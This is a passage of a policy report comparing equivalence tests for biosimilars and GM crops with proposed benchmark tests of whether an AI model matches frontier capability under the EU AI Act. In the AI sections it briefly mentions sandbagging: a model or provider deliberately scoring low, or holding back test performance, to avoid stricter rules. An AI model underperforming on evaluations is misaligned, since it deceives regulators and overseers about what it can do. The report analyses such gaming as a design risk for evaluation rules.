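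The FDA issued a new draft in 2019 and finalized it on 8 September 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA finalizes guidance on therapeutic protein biosimilars*). The final version describes the quality range as one possible approach and lets a company propose others, including an equivalence test. The two methods can reach opposite conclusions. In the table, the original again has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 3, and the company has measured ten lots of each product.

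| Biosimilar's lots | Quality range, 91 to 109 | Withdrawn test, margin of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 105, SD 2 | About 98 per cent inside: pass | Difference of 5: fail |
| Mean 100, SD 7 | About 80 per cent inside: fail | Interval from −4.3 to +4.3: pass |

The quality range checks where individual lots fall, while the withdrawn test compared only the means. Checking lots makes sense because a patient receives a dose from one lot, not an average of ten. But the range can miss a consistent shift to one side, such as that of the biosimilar with a mean of 105. The FDA handles this by judgement and may ask the company to justify a distribution that leans to one side of the original's. Unlike an equivalence test, the quality range also sets no explicit limit on the chance of wrongly finding the products similar.

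### Why regulators are dropping efficacy trials

For years, biosimilar developers ran studies in sequence and stopped when too little doubt remained to justify another. They started with laboratory studies, then assessed toxicity, then compared drug levels and immune reactions in people. According to *FDA Seeks to Accelerate Biosimilar Development by Easing Data Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the FDA's 2015 guidance recommended a comparative efficacy trial if uncertainty remained after these steps. Such a trial gives the biosimilar to one group of patients and the original medicine to another, then compares how well the groups do.

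A clinical trial is poor at detecting small differences between a biosimilar and the original medicine. Suppose a biosimilar is 10 per cent less potent, and this reduces the share of patients who respond from 60 to 59 per cent. The company would need about 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop. A good laboratory test could detect the lower potency from a few lots.

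Under a new FDA draft from October 2025, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*, most therapeutic proteins would no longer need an efficacy trial. FDA Law Blog's *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (2025) and RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars* describe the conditions. Both products should come from clonal cell lines (cells descended from a single cell), be highly purified and be possible to analyze thoroughly in the laboratory. Scientists should generally understand how the original's attributes relate to its efficacy. A study comparing drug levels in people has to be feasible and clinically relevant, and the company still has to assess immune reactions. An efficacy trial may still be necessary in some cases, such as for a product that acts locally, if drug levels in the blood are a poor guide to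 its effect.

FDA Law Blog objects that the draft gives little help in judging when laboratory data will be enough. A company is meant to consider the streamlined approach when its conditions are met, but it can't calculate in advance how much uncertainty the FDA will accept. The draft drew 23 comments, with broad support from groups representing biosimilar makers. PhRMA, the trade association for companies that develop original medicines, wanted to keep efficacy trials for new and complex products such as antibodies that bind several targets, according to RAPS (2026). PhRMA's members would benefit from slower competition, but the link between structure and effect is also likely to be least familiar for these new and complex products.

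The document was still a draft in March 2026. By then, the FDA had moved to withdraw its 2015 guidance and had approved 82 biosimilars, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Releases Updated Guidance on Biosimilar Development*.

The European Medicines Agency took nearly the same position in its own paper, adopted on 16 March 2026. It no longer expects efficacy trials for biosimilars that laboratories can characterise thoroughly, which it thinks will be the majority. One reason is that, in its experience, past efficacy trials generally added nothing decisive. The products in those trials had already gone through a detailed laboratory comparison, so this experience is weaker evidence that trials are unnecessary for proteins that are hard to analyse. The agency still wants trials where scientists don't understand how a medicine works or lack sensitive enough tests. It has also proposed changes to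 its main biosimilar guideline, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

### Substantial equivalence of foods

Regulators of GM crops began with a much looser comparison. In 1993, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed in *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* that regulators could judge a new food by comparing it with an existing one. If the new food was "substantially equivalent" to the old one, they could treat it the same way for safety purposes. People have eaten potatoes and maize for centuries without testing them like medicines, so the comparison meant regulators did not have to prove a whole food safe from scratch.

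Millstone, Brunner and Mayer criticised the idea in *Beyond "Substantial Equivalence"*, a commentary in *Nature* in October 1999. They pointed out that nobody had defined how different a GM food could be before it stopped being equivalent. In their view, the concept was a commercial and political judgement presented as science, and it gave officials an excuse not to require toxicological tests. They also objected that the developer of soya beans that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate had analysed beans from unsprayed plants, although farmers would spray the crop and spraying could change its chemistry. They wanted regulators to test GM foods more like new medicines, pesticides or food additives.

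Replies appeared in *Nature* within days. Kearns and Mayers defended substantial equivalence as a useful tool and denied that it was a substitute for a safety assessment. The comparison identified differences, which regulators could then investigate with nutritional, toxicological or immunological tests. The plant scientists Trewavas and Leaver argued that conventional breeding also changes plants in ways breeders can't predict but doesn't face the same scrutiny.

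The critics were right that the comparison needed a margin. Without one, no result clearly counts as a failure, and officials who wanted to approve a crop could always call a difference insubstantial. The defenders had the better argument about the comparison's purpose. If it only decides what to examine next, a finding of equivalence doesn't end the investigation. EU law has since adopted something from both sides. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) describes the comparison as the starting point of a risk assessment and sets out a statistical method with explicit limits. It also requires developers of a herbicide-tolerant crop to test it both with and without the intended herbicide.

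### The field trial

The method in the regulation comes from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and compares the GM crop with two references. One is the conventional counterpart, a non-GM plant whose genes are as close as possible to those of the GM plant apart from the modification. The other is a group of ordinary commercial varieties with a history of safe use. Comparing the GM crop with its counterpart shows what the modification may have changed. How much such a change matters is then judged against the differences among the commercial varieties, which people already eat.

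All of these plants grow together in randomly assigned plots within one field. Weather and soil affect a crop's composition, so figures for commercial varieties from another farm or year could overstate or understate the natural variation under the trial's conditions. The developer has to repeat the trial at eight or more sites that represent where farmers will grow the crop. Each site normally needs at least three commercial varieties and four plots of each kind of plant, and the whole trial needs at least six different varieties. The smallest standard trial therefore has 160 plots (5 kinds of plant × 4 plots × 8 sites). A herbicide-tolerant crop needs 192, because the trial also includes GM plants treated with conventional herbicides instead of the intended one.

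Laboratories then measure nutrients, natural toxins, known allergens and substances that interfere with digestion, among other things. Researchers also record characteristics such as yield, flowering time and resistance to pests. For each of these attributes, or endpoints, the developer runs two tests. In the difference test, the developer looks for evidence that the GM crop differs from its counterpart. In the equivalence test, the developer uses the two one-sided tests procedure to show that the crop is within set limits of the commercial varieties.

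Running both tests keeps readers from treating a non-significant difference as proof of sameness, and from being alarmed by a difference that is measurable but tiny. The regulation requires all the endpoints to appear together on one or a few graphs. *A Statistical Assessment of Differences and Equivalences* also proposes this, to help readers interpret them.

### One nutrient in a GM maize

Suppose a company measures a vitamin in its GM maize, and six commercial varieties contain 84, 92, 98, 102, 108 and 116 units per kilogram. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is simpler than EFSA's, which usually works with logarithms and separates out the variation between sites and between parts of a field. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 11.4.

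The equivalence limits should cover the range in which another ordinary variety would be likely to fall. With only six varieties, a 95 per cent range for a seventh is

100 ± 2.57 × 11.4 × √(1 + 1/6)

The multiplier 2.57 accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few varieties, and the term 1/6 for the uncertainty in estimating their mean. The limits are about 68 and 132 units.

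The conventional counterpart contains 104 units and the GM maize 112. The difference is 8 units, and if its standard error is 3, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about +3 to +13. The interval excludes zero, so the GM maize differs significantly from its counterpart. To show both tests on one graph, the company converts the equivalence limits to differences from the counterpart, which gives 68 − 104 = −36 and 132 − 104 = +28. The whole interval lies between these limits, so the maize is also equivalent to the commercial varieties.

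The regulation distinguishes seven possible outcomes. The intervals below are further invented results for the same vitamin, some of them from much noisier trials.

| Type | Interval for GM maize minus counterpart | Difference test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 to +7 | No difference shown | Equivalent |
| 2 | +3 to +13 | Different | Equivalent |
| 3 | −5 to +35 | No difference shown | Equivalence more likely than not |
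| 4 | +14 to +34 | Different | Equivalence more likely than not |
| 5 | −2 to +62 | No difference shown | Non-equivalence more likely than not |
| 6 | +20 to +44 | Different | Non-equivalence more likely than not |
| 7 | +32 to +48 | Different | Not equivalent |

Types 3 to 6 divide the inconclusive results by whether the estimate, the middle of the interval, is inside or outside the limits. This is more informative than giving them all a single label. But "more likely" is loose wording, because a confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the maize is equivalent.

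The result also depends on which commercial varieties the company plants. If it had planted varieties with 96 and 104 units instead of those with 84 and 116, the mean would still be 100, but the standard deviation would fall to 5.8. The limits would be 84 and 116 units, or −20 and +12 from the counterpart. The same interval of +3 to +13 would cross the upper limit, and the result would move from type 2 to type 4 even though the GM maize had not changed. A company that wanted wide limits could include unusual varieties, which is presumably why the regulation requires it to justify its choice explicitly.

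Natural variation is a reasonable source of limits for food because people have long eaten the varieties at both ends of the range. But it can't provide a limit for a substance that no ordinary variety contains, so the regulation requires separate toxicological work on new proteins and other new constituents. In its 2013 form, it also required a 90-day feeding study in rodents for every crop with a single genetic modification. The Commission included this requirement because it had been unable to define how much uncertainty should trigger such a study, national experts disagreed, and it wanted to improve consumer confidence. If a crop has no suitable counterpart, no comparison can be made, and the developer must have the food assessed as a novel one.

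### When one attribute fails

With dozens of endpoints, some will look abnormal by chance. If a developer compared 60 endpoints of two identical crops using 90 per cent intervals, about six would show a significant difference. The European Commission acknowledges this, but the developer still has to report and discuss every significant difference, focusing on whether it matters biologically. If an endpoint shows a difference or a lack of equivalence, the developer must check whether the effect varies between sites, then list the characteristics that need more investigation. A high level of one vitamin does not make the application fail, but it may lead to additional nutritional or toxicological studies.

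Biosimilar regulators treat some failures much more severely than others. The FDA considers the analytical data as a whole, so it can still find that the products are highly similar when a single assay misses its criterion. The company can submit more evidence, or change its manufacturing process and test again. If it changes the process, it has to check that correcting one attribute hasn't affected the others.

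The European Medicines Agency is more explicit about which failures a company can justify. Differences in the protein's electrical charge are common and often harmless, for instance when they come from a clipped end known not to affect patients. Differences in the attached sugars are harder to justify if they affect how an antibody recruits immune cells. A product whose biological activity falls outside the range is unlikely to be approved as a biosimilar. The agency won't accept clinical data as justification for a substantial difference in quality, because it considers differences that could matter to patients incompatible with the idea of a biosimilar. A company also can't normally use reassuring results from a cruder test to justify a difference found by a sensitive laboratory test.

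Regulators tolerate a failed attribute for different reasons in the two regimes. A biosimilar has to be a close copy of one product, so regulators excuse a difference only if they have good reason to think it is clinically irrelevant. A GM crop may be deliberately different, and the comparison mainly helps regulators find differences that need their own safety assessment. In both cases, reviewers look at what the attribute does before deciding how much its failure matters. Neither regime has a formula that combines all the measurements into a single score.

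### A profile of AI capabilities

Under the same approach, a parity test for AI would compare a profile of capabilities instead of one average score. Nobody has adopted such a profile as a legal test. In the illustration below, a regulator allows the candidate model to score up to 5 points below the reference on each test. The regulator uses the crop categories but drops the upper limit, because the standard is "match or exceed".

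| Capability | Risk | 90 per cent interval, candidate minus reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | High | −3 to +5 | Shown to match |
| Finding flaws in software | High | −8 to 0 | Unclear, match more likely |
| Completing long programming tasks | High | −13 to −3 | Unclear, shortfall more likely |
| Translating between languages | Low | −15 to −9 | Shown to fall short |

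The profile shows that the candidate matches the reference in one of the most sensitive areas and may match it in another. A single score might hide this by making the candidate look behind, since the average of the four estimates is about −6. The candidate's weak translation lowers that average but does not reduce how much it could help with a dangerous biology experiment.

A regulator would still need a rule for combining the results for each capability, and the two obvious rules work badly. Suppose there are ten capabilities and the results are independent. If the candidate must match the reference in all ten, a model that is exactly as capable and has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test would pass them all only 11 per cent of the time. If one match is enough, a model that falls short by exactly the margin on every capability, and so has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test,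 would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which would make both figures less extreme, but the regulator would have to set the error rate for the whole profile as well as for each test.

The biosimilar rule for critical attributes would also have the wrong effect if a regulator copied it directly. A biosimilar that fails on potency loses its claim to be similar, which protects patients. But if a model left the stricter class whenever it fell short on one critical capability, its provider could neglect that capability or hold back the model's performance on the test. Under a more cautious rule, a match in any high-risk area would lead to closer examination, much as a flagged endpoint leads to further studies of a crop.

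Ranking the capabilities in advance would make such a rule more predictable. The regulator could follow the FDA in treating a capability as high-risk if it is dangerous in even one way, and in ranking it higher when nobody knows what a higher score would mean in practice. But it would have less science to draw on than biosimilar regulators, who can connect a protein's structure to its effects and check their predictions against decades of manufacturing changes. Benchmark scores still lack such a link to practical effects, so replacing practical trials with benchmarks would be premature.

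The rule about sensitive tests could apply to AI models almost unchanged. If a difficult benchmark separates two models, equal scores on an easy one shouldn't override that result, because both models may have solved nearly every easy question. The rule would stop providers from using a crude test to hide a model's strength and regulators from using one to dismiss a real shortfall.

Limits based on natural variation are harder to transfer to AI. For medicines, these limits come from variation between lots of one product, which would correspond roughly to repeated runs of one model. For crops, they come from variation between varieties, which would correspond to variation across a group of frontier models and would usually give much wider limits. Commercial maize varieties are also included in the comparison because they have a history of safe use, whereas frontier models would be included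 because they are the most capable. Their spread could show how much leading models differ, but not which differences are harmless.

The crop regulation also requires developers to submit their raw data and statistical code in an editable form, so that a regulator can repeat the analysis with a different statistical model or without a doubtful site. AI testing could adopt a similar rule with little effort by requiring the model's answer to every question on every attempt, together with the software that graded the answers.

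## How AI models are compared today

Officials and researchers already have several ways to judge whether two AI models are alike, but none is a legal test of whether a model matches the frontier. The closest is a weighted benchmark score that three researchers proposed to the European Commission in 2025. Under EU rules, comparisons between models also determine when a modified model counts as new and when a provider can skip part of a safety assessment. A few research teams outside government have begun using the same equivalence tests as drug companies.

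### A weighted score with GPT-4o as the threshold

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how a regulator could decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The regulator would run the model on several benchmarks, combine the results into one score, and check whether it reaches the score of a chosen reference model. The paper was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it as an external study and not as the Commission's position.

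Their worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has academic questions with ten answer options each, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The researchers ran these on 33 models and applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 69 per cent of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. If P, G, M and H are the fractions of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval that a model solves, the formula is

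Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The last term puts the average of the 33 models at zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' results on it were the least spread out. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 per cent of the four sets, which gives a score of 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues use this score as their example threshold for high-impact capabilities. They chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and leave the real choice to the regulator. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices.

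To save money, a regulator would test in three steps, with cut-offs that are also only illustrative:

1. The model takes MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65 per cent, testing stops and the regulator doesn't assume high-impact capabilities.
2. It takes GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40 and 45 per cent. The wording leaves open whether a model drops out by missing one of these or only by missing both.
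3. It takes the remaining benchmarks, and the regulator calculates the overall score.

The researchers recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. Several of the benchmarks they suggested have become outdated. They already suspected that HumanEval no longer separated leading models. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, mention later findings of defective tests and contamination risks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that the proposal recommends for the third step.

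At each update, the threshold should fall between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest, so somebody has to decide which models are the most advanced before setting it. The formula can then sort other models consistently, but it relies on that earlier judgment of where the frontier begins.

A single score also lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 1.11, which passes the threshold. It did worse than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, about the same on GPQA-diamond, and much better in mathematics. Using the formula to decide the legal question of whether it matches GPT-4o means treating the four benchmarks as interchangeable.

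### How far chance can move the score

GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198), or 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying this by the benchmark's weight of 3.27 gives a standard error of 0.12 on the overall score, before counting error from the other three benchmarks. A 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.23 in each direction, and three other models in the example are within that distance of GPT-4o.

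One of them, Mistral Large, scored 0.94. With four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, it would have crossed the threshold, and the proposed rule would have classed it as having high-impact capabilities.

The testing instructions call for averaging three runs on GPQA-diamond, which reduces this error a little. If half of the variance came from a model answering the same question differently between runs, averaging three runs would lower the standard error from 0.12 to about 0.09. The threshold is GPT-4o's measured score, so it also contains random error.

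The early cut-offs have the same problem. GPT-4o's score on GPQA-diamond was 3.9 points above the 40 per cent mark, just over one standard error. In a single run on a fresh set of equally hard questions, GPT-4o would have roughly a 13 per cent chance of falling below the mark, so even the reference model might miss the second step's cut-off. For SWE-bench Verified, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of the 500 tasks to limit costs. If a model solves half of those, its score has a standard error of 7 points, which is larger than many plausible margins.

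The annexes contain a robustness test but no allowance for error at the threshold. The researchers added random noise to the benchmark results and checked how much the ranking of the 33 models changed. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the rank correlation was 0.966, which means that 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. With 5 points, 23 pairs did. The researchers concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. They described the noise as large, although 2.5 points is less than the standard error on GPQA-diamond.

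Most of those pairs were very unlikely to change order, because the scores range from −3.96 to 3.11. The robustness test doesn't measure how often a model near the threshold lands on the wrong side, which its provider would want to know. In the terms used for medicines, the proposal has a reference but no margin and no cap on the error rate. A model exactly as capable as GPT-4o would reach the threshold only about half the time.

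The example also shows how a faulty set-up could keep a strong model out of the stricter class. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of its text allowance before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and call the exercise a proof of concept. They also propose safeguards against sandbagging (scoring low on purpose), such as giving priority to the regulator's own result if it is substantially better than the provider's.

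### When a modified model counts as a new one

After releasing a model, a provider may retrain part of it, compress it, or remove something it has learned. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a second study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine how much a model's behaviour must change before it is a different model. Here the reference is the same model before the change, so it is easy to identify.

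Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate each model's level in four cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences. If the levels change by +0.2, 0, −0.5 and +0.1, the total distance is 0.8. Testers could instead take only the largest change, 0.5, but the sum tracks a series of small modifications better. If two successive changes push a capability in the same direction, or affect different capabilities, their distances add up exactly to the distance from the original. A regulator that kept comparing with the original could use the sum to catch the kind of gradual drift that led to the metal hip implant. For a parity test, the measure has a serious flaw, because it counts a large improvement the same as a large loss.

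The other method compares answers to individual questions. Two models can both solve 80 per cent of a benchmark while failing on different questions, and their scores would not reveal this. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each model simply picks one option, the observed agreement is the share of questions on which both pick the same one. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option. With k options per question, and a₁ and a₂ as the models' accuracies, the agreement expected from two unrelated models is

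a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right by chance, and the second covers those on which they happen to give the same wrong answer. A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.653. If they give the same answer to 85 per cent of the questions, CAPA is 0.57. If they agree on only 70 per cent, it is 0.13, even though both still score 80 per cent.

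High agreement doesn't rule out an important change in ability. A modified model could answer all the easy and moderate questions as before but solve many of the hardest ones for the first time. CAPA also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The researchers therefore consider capability profiles more suitable for general-purpose models and CAPA useful for detecting narrow changes.

Neither method comes with a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one is needed because even an unmodified model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, but they regard where to set it as a policy choice. They don't propose an error rate either.

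Because testing every modified model is a burden, they also consider stand-in measures such as the cost of the modification, the computation it used, or the amount and variety of data. These measures would need validating first. For compression, researchers could store several models at 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit precision and measure how much each profile changes. If precision predicted the change well, a regulator could use it to set a level of compression that keeps the change in capability acceptable. The result would apply only to that technique, because some ways of retraining a model achieve the same effect with much less computation than others. The direction of the change also matters, since adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

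### One third of the original compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already use training compute as a stand-in for how much a modified model differs from the original. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute.

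For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 2 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it has to use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a sixth of the limit this model would have if the company knew the figure. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company crosses the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

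The Commission justifies the fraction by saying it expects that much compute to produce a significant change. It presents no measurements linking a third of the compute, rather than a tenth or a half, to any particular change in capability. The rule is easy to apply and treats large and small models alike, since the compute needed for a given modification grows roughly with a model's size. But it doesn't measure how much a modification changes what the model can do. A company might make a model much better at one dangerous task with a small, specialised dataset and stay far below the limit.

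The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It may revise the rule. For now, the rule is useful as a simple filter, much like the 10^25 threshold, and has similar weaknesses as a test of capability.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Once a model is in the stricter class, a different comparison can reduce its provider's work. Providers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they meet their duties, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, includes the principle that providers need not repeat earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate.

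The Code also exempts providers of "similarly safe or safer" models from publishing summaries of those models' safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers must normally have independent outside experts evaluate a model, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists an exception for models already shown to be comparably safe. Another exception applies if a provider can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

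*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the similarity clause with three models that Anthropic might train together. If the company can demonstrate the safety of Opus, the largest, and applies similar protections to the smaller Sonnet, it could rely on the clause for Sonnet. The reference model can therefore be the provider's own, and the provider benefits from a finding of similarity, as the maker of a generic medicine does.

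The safety comparison also runs in the opposite direction from a parity test. Suppose a regulator measured one dangerous skill and allowed a margin of 5 points. A candidate would match the frontier if its score were no more than 5 points below the reference's, and it would be similarly safe, as far as this skill is concerned, if its score were no more than 5 points above. If the interval for the difference between the candidate's score and the reference's ran from −3 to +2 points, the candidate would meet both conditions. It would therefore belong in the stricter class, and some of the reference's safety evidence could also apply to it. An interval of −12 to −8 would show that the candidate is less dangerous in this respect and falls short of parity.

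Two equally capable models may not be equally safe, because their protections against misuse may be very different. This is why the example of Opus and Sonnet requires similar protections as well as a comparison of the models.

### An equivalence test with two references

Some AI researchers have adopted the two one-sided tests procedure directly. One of the clearest examples is *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, by Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). They wanted a cheap model to replace an expensive one in turning plain-language instructions for a customer service centre, such as raising a caller's priority every ten seconds, into a workflow that software can run.

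The team tested the models on 635 artificial instructions with known solutions. The cheap model, GPT-5.3-chat, answers without a long reasoning phase. Given one long prompt, it produced a valid workflow 56.4 per cent of the time. The team then built a system in which the model selects the relevant parts of the platform's vocabulary and writes a short outline, which ordinary software expands into the full workflow. This raised the share of valid workflows to 80.6 per cent.

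The two reference models, GPT-5.2 (79.8 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (84.1 per cent), were reasoning models given only the long prompt. All the models received the same instructions, so the team could compare them case by case. The team set a margin of 5 points in advance and used 90 per cent intervals. It also tested GPT-4.1, an older model, in its best configuration. The last column below applies the one-sided rule for "match or exceed" to the team's intervals.

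| Candidate and reference | Difference (points) | 90 per cent interval | Smallest margin for equivalence | One-sided result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.2 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | 4 | Shown to match |
| GPT-5.3-chat and Opus 4.6 | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.5 | 7 | Inconclusive |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | 12 | Inconclusive, by a tenth of a point |
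| GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 | −12.6 | −15.9 to −9.3 | More than 15 | Shown to fall short |

GPT-5.3-chat is equivalent to GPT-5.2 within a margin of 5 points, but to Opus 4.6 only within a margin of 7. An ordinary difference test would have missed this distinction, because neither gap was significant (p = 0.067 for Opus). Iyer and colleagues describe the Opus result as near-parity and don't claim a match.

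GPT-5.3-chat used the whole new system in this comparison, while the reference models had only a prompt. When Opus 4.6 also used part of the system, it reached 88.8 per cent and led by 8.2 points. The result therefore shows that a cheap model with good tools can match a reasoning model without them. This is what a business needs to know, but a regulator testing for parity would normally have to give both models the same help, or the best help available for each.

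The precision of the intervals is a smaller concern. Opus 4.6 itself judged which workflows were valid. Two of the researchers judged 100 of the same workflows without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 91 per cent. The 635 instructions belong to only seven families, and each model's overall success rate is uncertain by 15 to 25 points once the analysis allows for this grouping. Comparing models on the same instructions removes much of that uncertainty, but the intervals in the table may still be too narrow if the gap between two models varies from family to family. Each model also attempted each instruction only once.

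### Where researchers get their margins

The column of smallest margins is helpful. Each figure is roughly the end of the 90 per cent interval further from zero, rounded up, so readers can treat it as a 95 per cent upper bound on the size of the true difference. The results show that GPT-5.3-chat is close enough to Opus 4.6 for readers who can tolerate a difference of 8 points, but they are inconclusive for those who can tolerate only 3. Using the 7-point figure as the margin for the same test would have made the 5 per cent error rate meaningless, because that figure comes from the results themselves.

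The team describes its original margin of 5 points as "a strict operating tolerance" and gives no further derivation. Other papers from 2026 use different margins for different reasons. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested whether prompt wording affects results on the American law school entrance exam. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people compare ten models' answers with experts' answers. *NOLLI*, the puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, had the widest margin.

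| Paper | Comparison | Margin (points) | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku | One model with different prompts | 2 | 1,037 questions give enough power |
| Iyer and colleagues | Different models | 5 | Operating tolerance |
| Aledhari and colleagues | Different models | 5, and 3 as a stricter check | Smallest effect of interest |
| *NOLLI* | One model in two languages | 10 | Width of the benchmark's difficulty bands |

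Ku based the 2-point margin on what the test can detect rather than on how large a difference matters. Ku ran no equivalence test on an exam of 77 questions because the sample was too small to support that margin. Even with 1,037 questions, the two smallest models failed to show equivalence in any of nine comparisons, although the overall difference tests had found no effect of the prompt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 showed equivalence in all nine.

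That was easier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 because both solved about 98 or 99 per cent of the questions, which left little room for a difference. Near the top of a scale, two models can fall within a margin set in percentage points even if one makes far more mistakes than the other. GPT-5 scored 98.8 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored 97.2. The gap of 1.6 points is inside Ku's margin, but Kimi made more than twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.

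Something similar can happen at the bottom of a scale. Aledhari and colleagues found that, among eight of their ten models, all 28 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and 24 were equivalent with a margin of 3. On average, people had rated these eight models' answers between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful" to the expert's answer. A good answer that differed from the expert's could also get a low rating. The eight models may be alike, or their scores may be close only because they are all near the bottom of the scale.

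The other two, Claude and Gemini, did much better, deviating from the experts' answers by a similar amount on average (47.0 and 49.4 per cent). But Gemini deviated by only 26.3 per cent in reasoning and by 82.7 per cent in specialist knowledge, while Claude deviated by 40.1 and 45.9 per cent. An equivalence test on the averages could miss these differences, even with a very small margin.

*NOLLI* gives the most specific reason for its margin. Its designers adjusted the puzzles until a reference model's accuracy fell within 10 points of a target for each level of difficulty, so they treat gaps of less than 10 points between languages as below the benchmark's resolution. That is reasonable for comparing two languages, but a regulator would need further justification to use the same margin for comparing models. On the English versions of the translated puzzles, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini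 3.1 scored 83.4, 79.6 and 75.8 per cent, all within 10 points of one another. Qwen3.5-397B, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 68.3, which is within 10 points of Gemini but 15 points behind GPT-5.5.

A convincing equivalence test also needs evidence that it could have detected a difference. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can detect when somebody has altered their internal computations. In more than 78,000 measurements on eight models, their reports were no better than guessing. Ferrara also calculated how large an effect the data could have missed. A model that is purely guessing has a 50 per cent chance of rating an altered run higher than an unaltered one, and any advantage over this was below 0.15 percentage points. To check that the test could detect this ability, Ferrara trained a model to recognise such alterations, and it correctly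 identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones in the same test.

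## Choosing the reference models and the margin for an AI test

Researchers who compare AI models can pick any reference and any margin, as long as readers can see what they picked. A regulator applying a parity test under the AI Act would have to defend both choices to a provider they might disadvantage. Suppose, ignoring sampling error for now, that the three leading models score 80, 78 and 76 per cent on a broad test, last year's best model scored 68, and a candidate scores 75. The regulator would still have to choose a reference and a margin to classify the candidate.

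### The best model, the weakest, or the whole group

Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural. With a margin of 3 points, the threshold would be 77 for matching the best of the three models and 73 for matching the weakest. The candidate misses the higher threshold but clears the lower one.

Using only the best model as the reference avoids an argument about which others belong in the group, but a single release can then raise the score that every other model has to match. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* for November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable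 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). With a margin of 5 points, Gemini 4 Argon would have matched the best model in October and fallen short in November. The two former leaders would have been exactly 5 points behind, at the limit of the margin.

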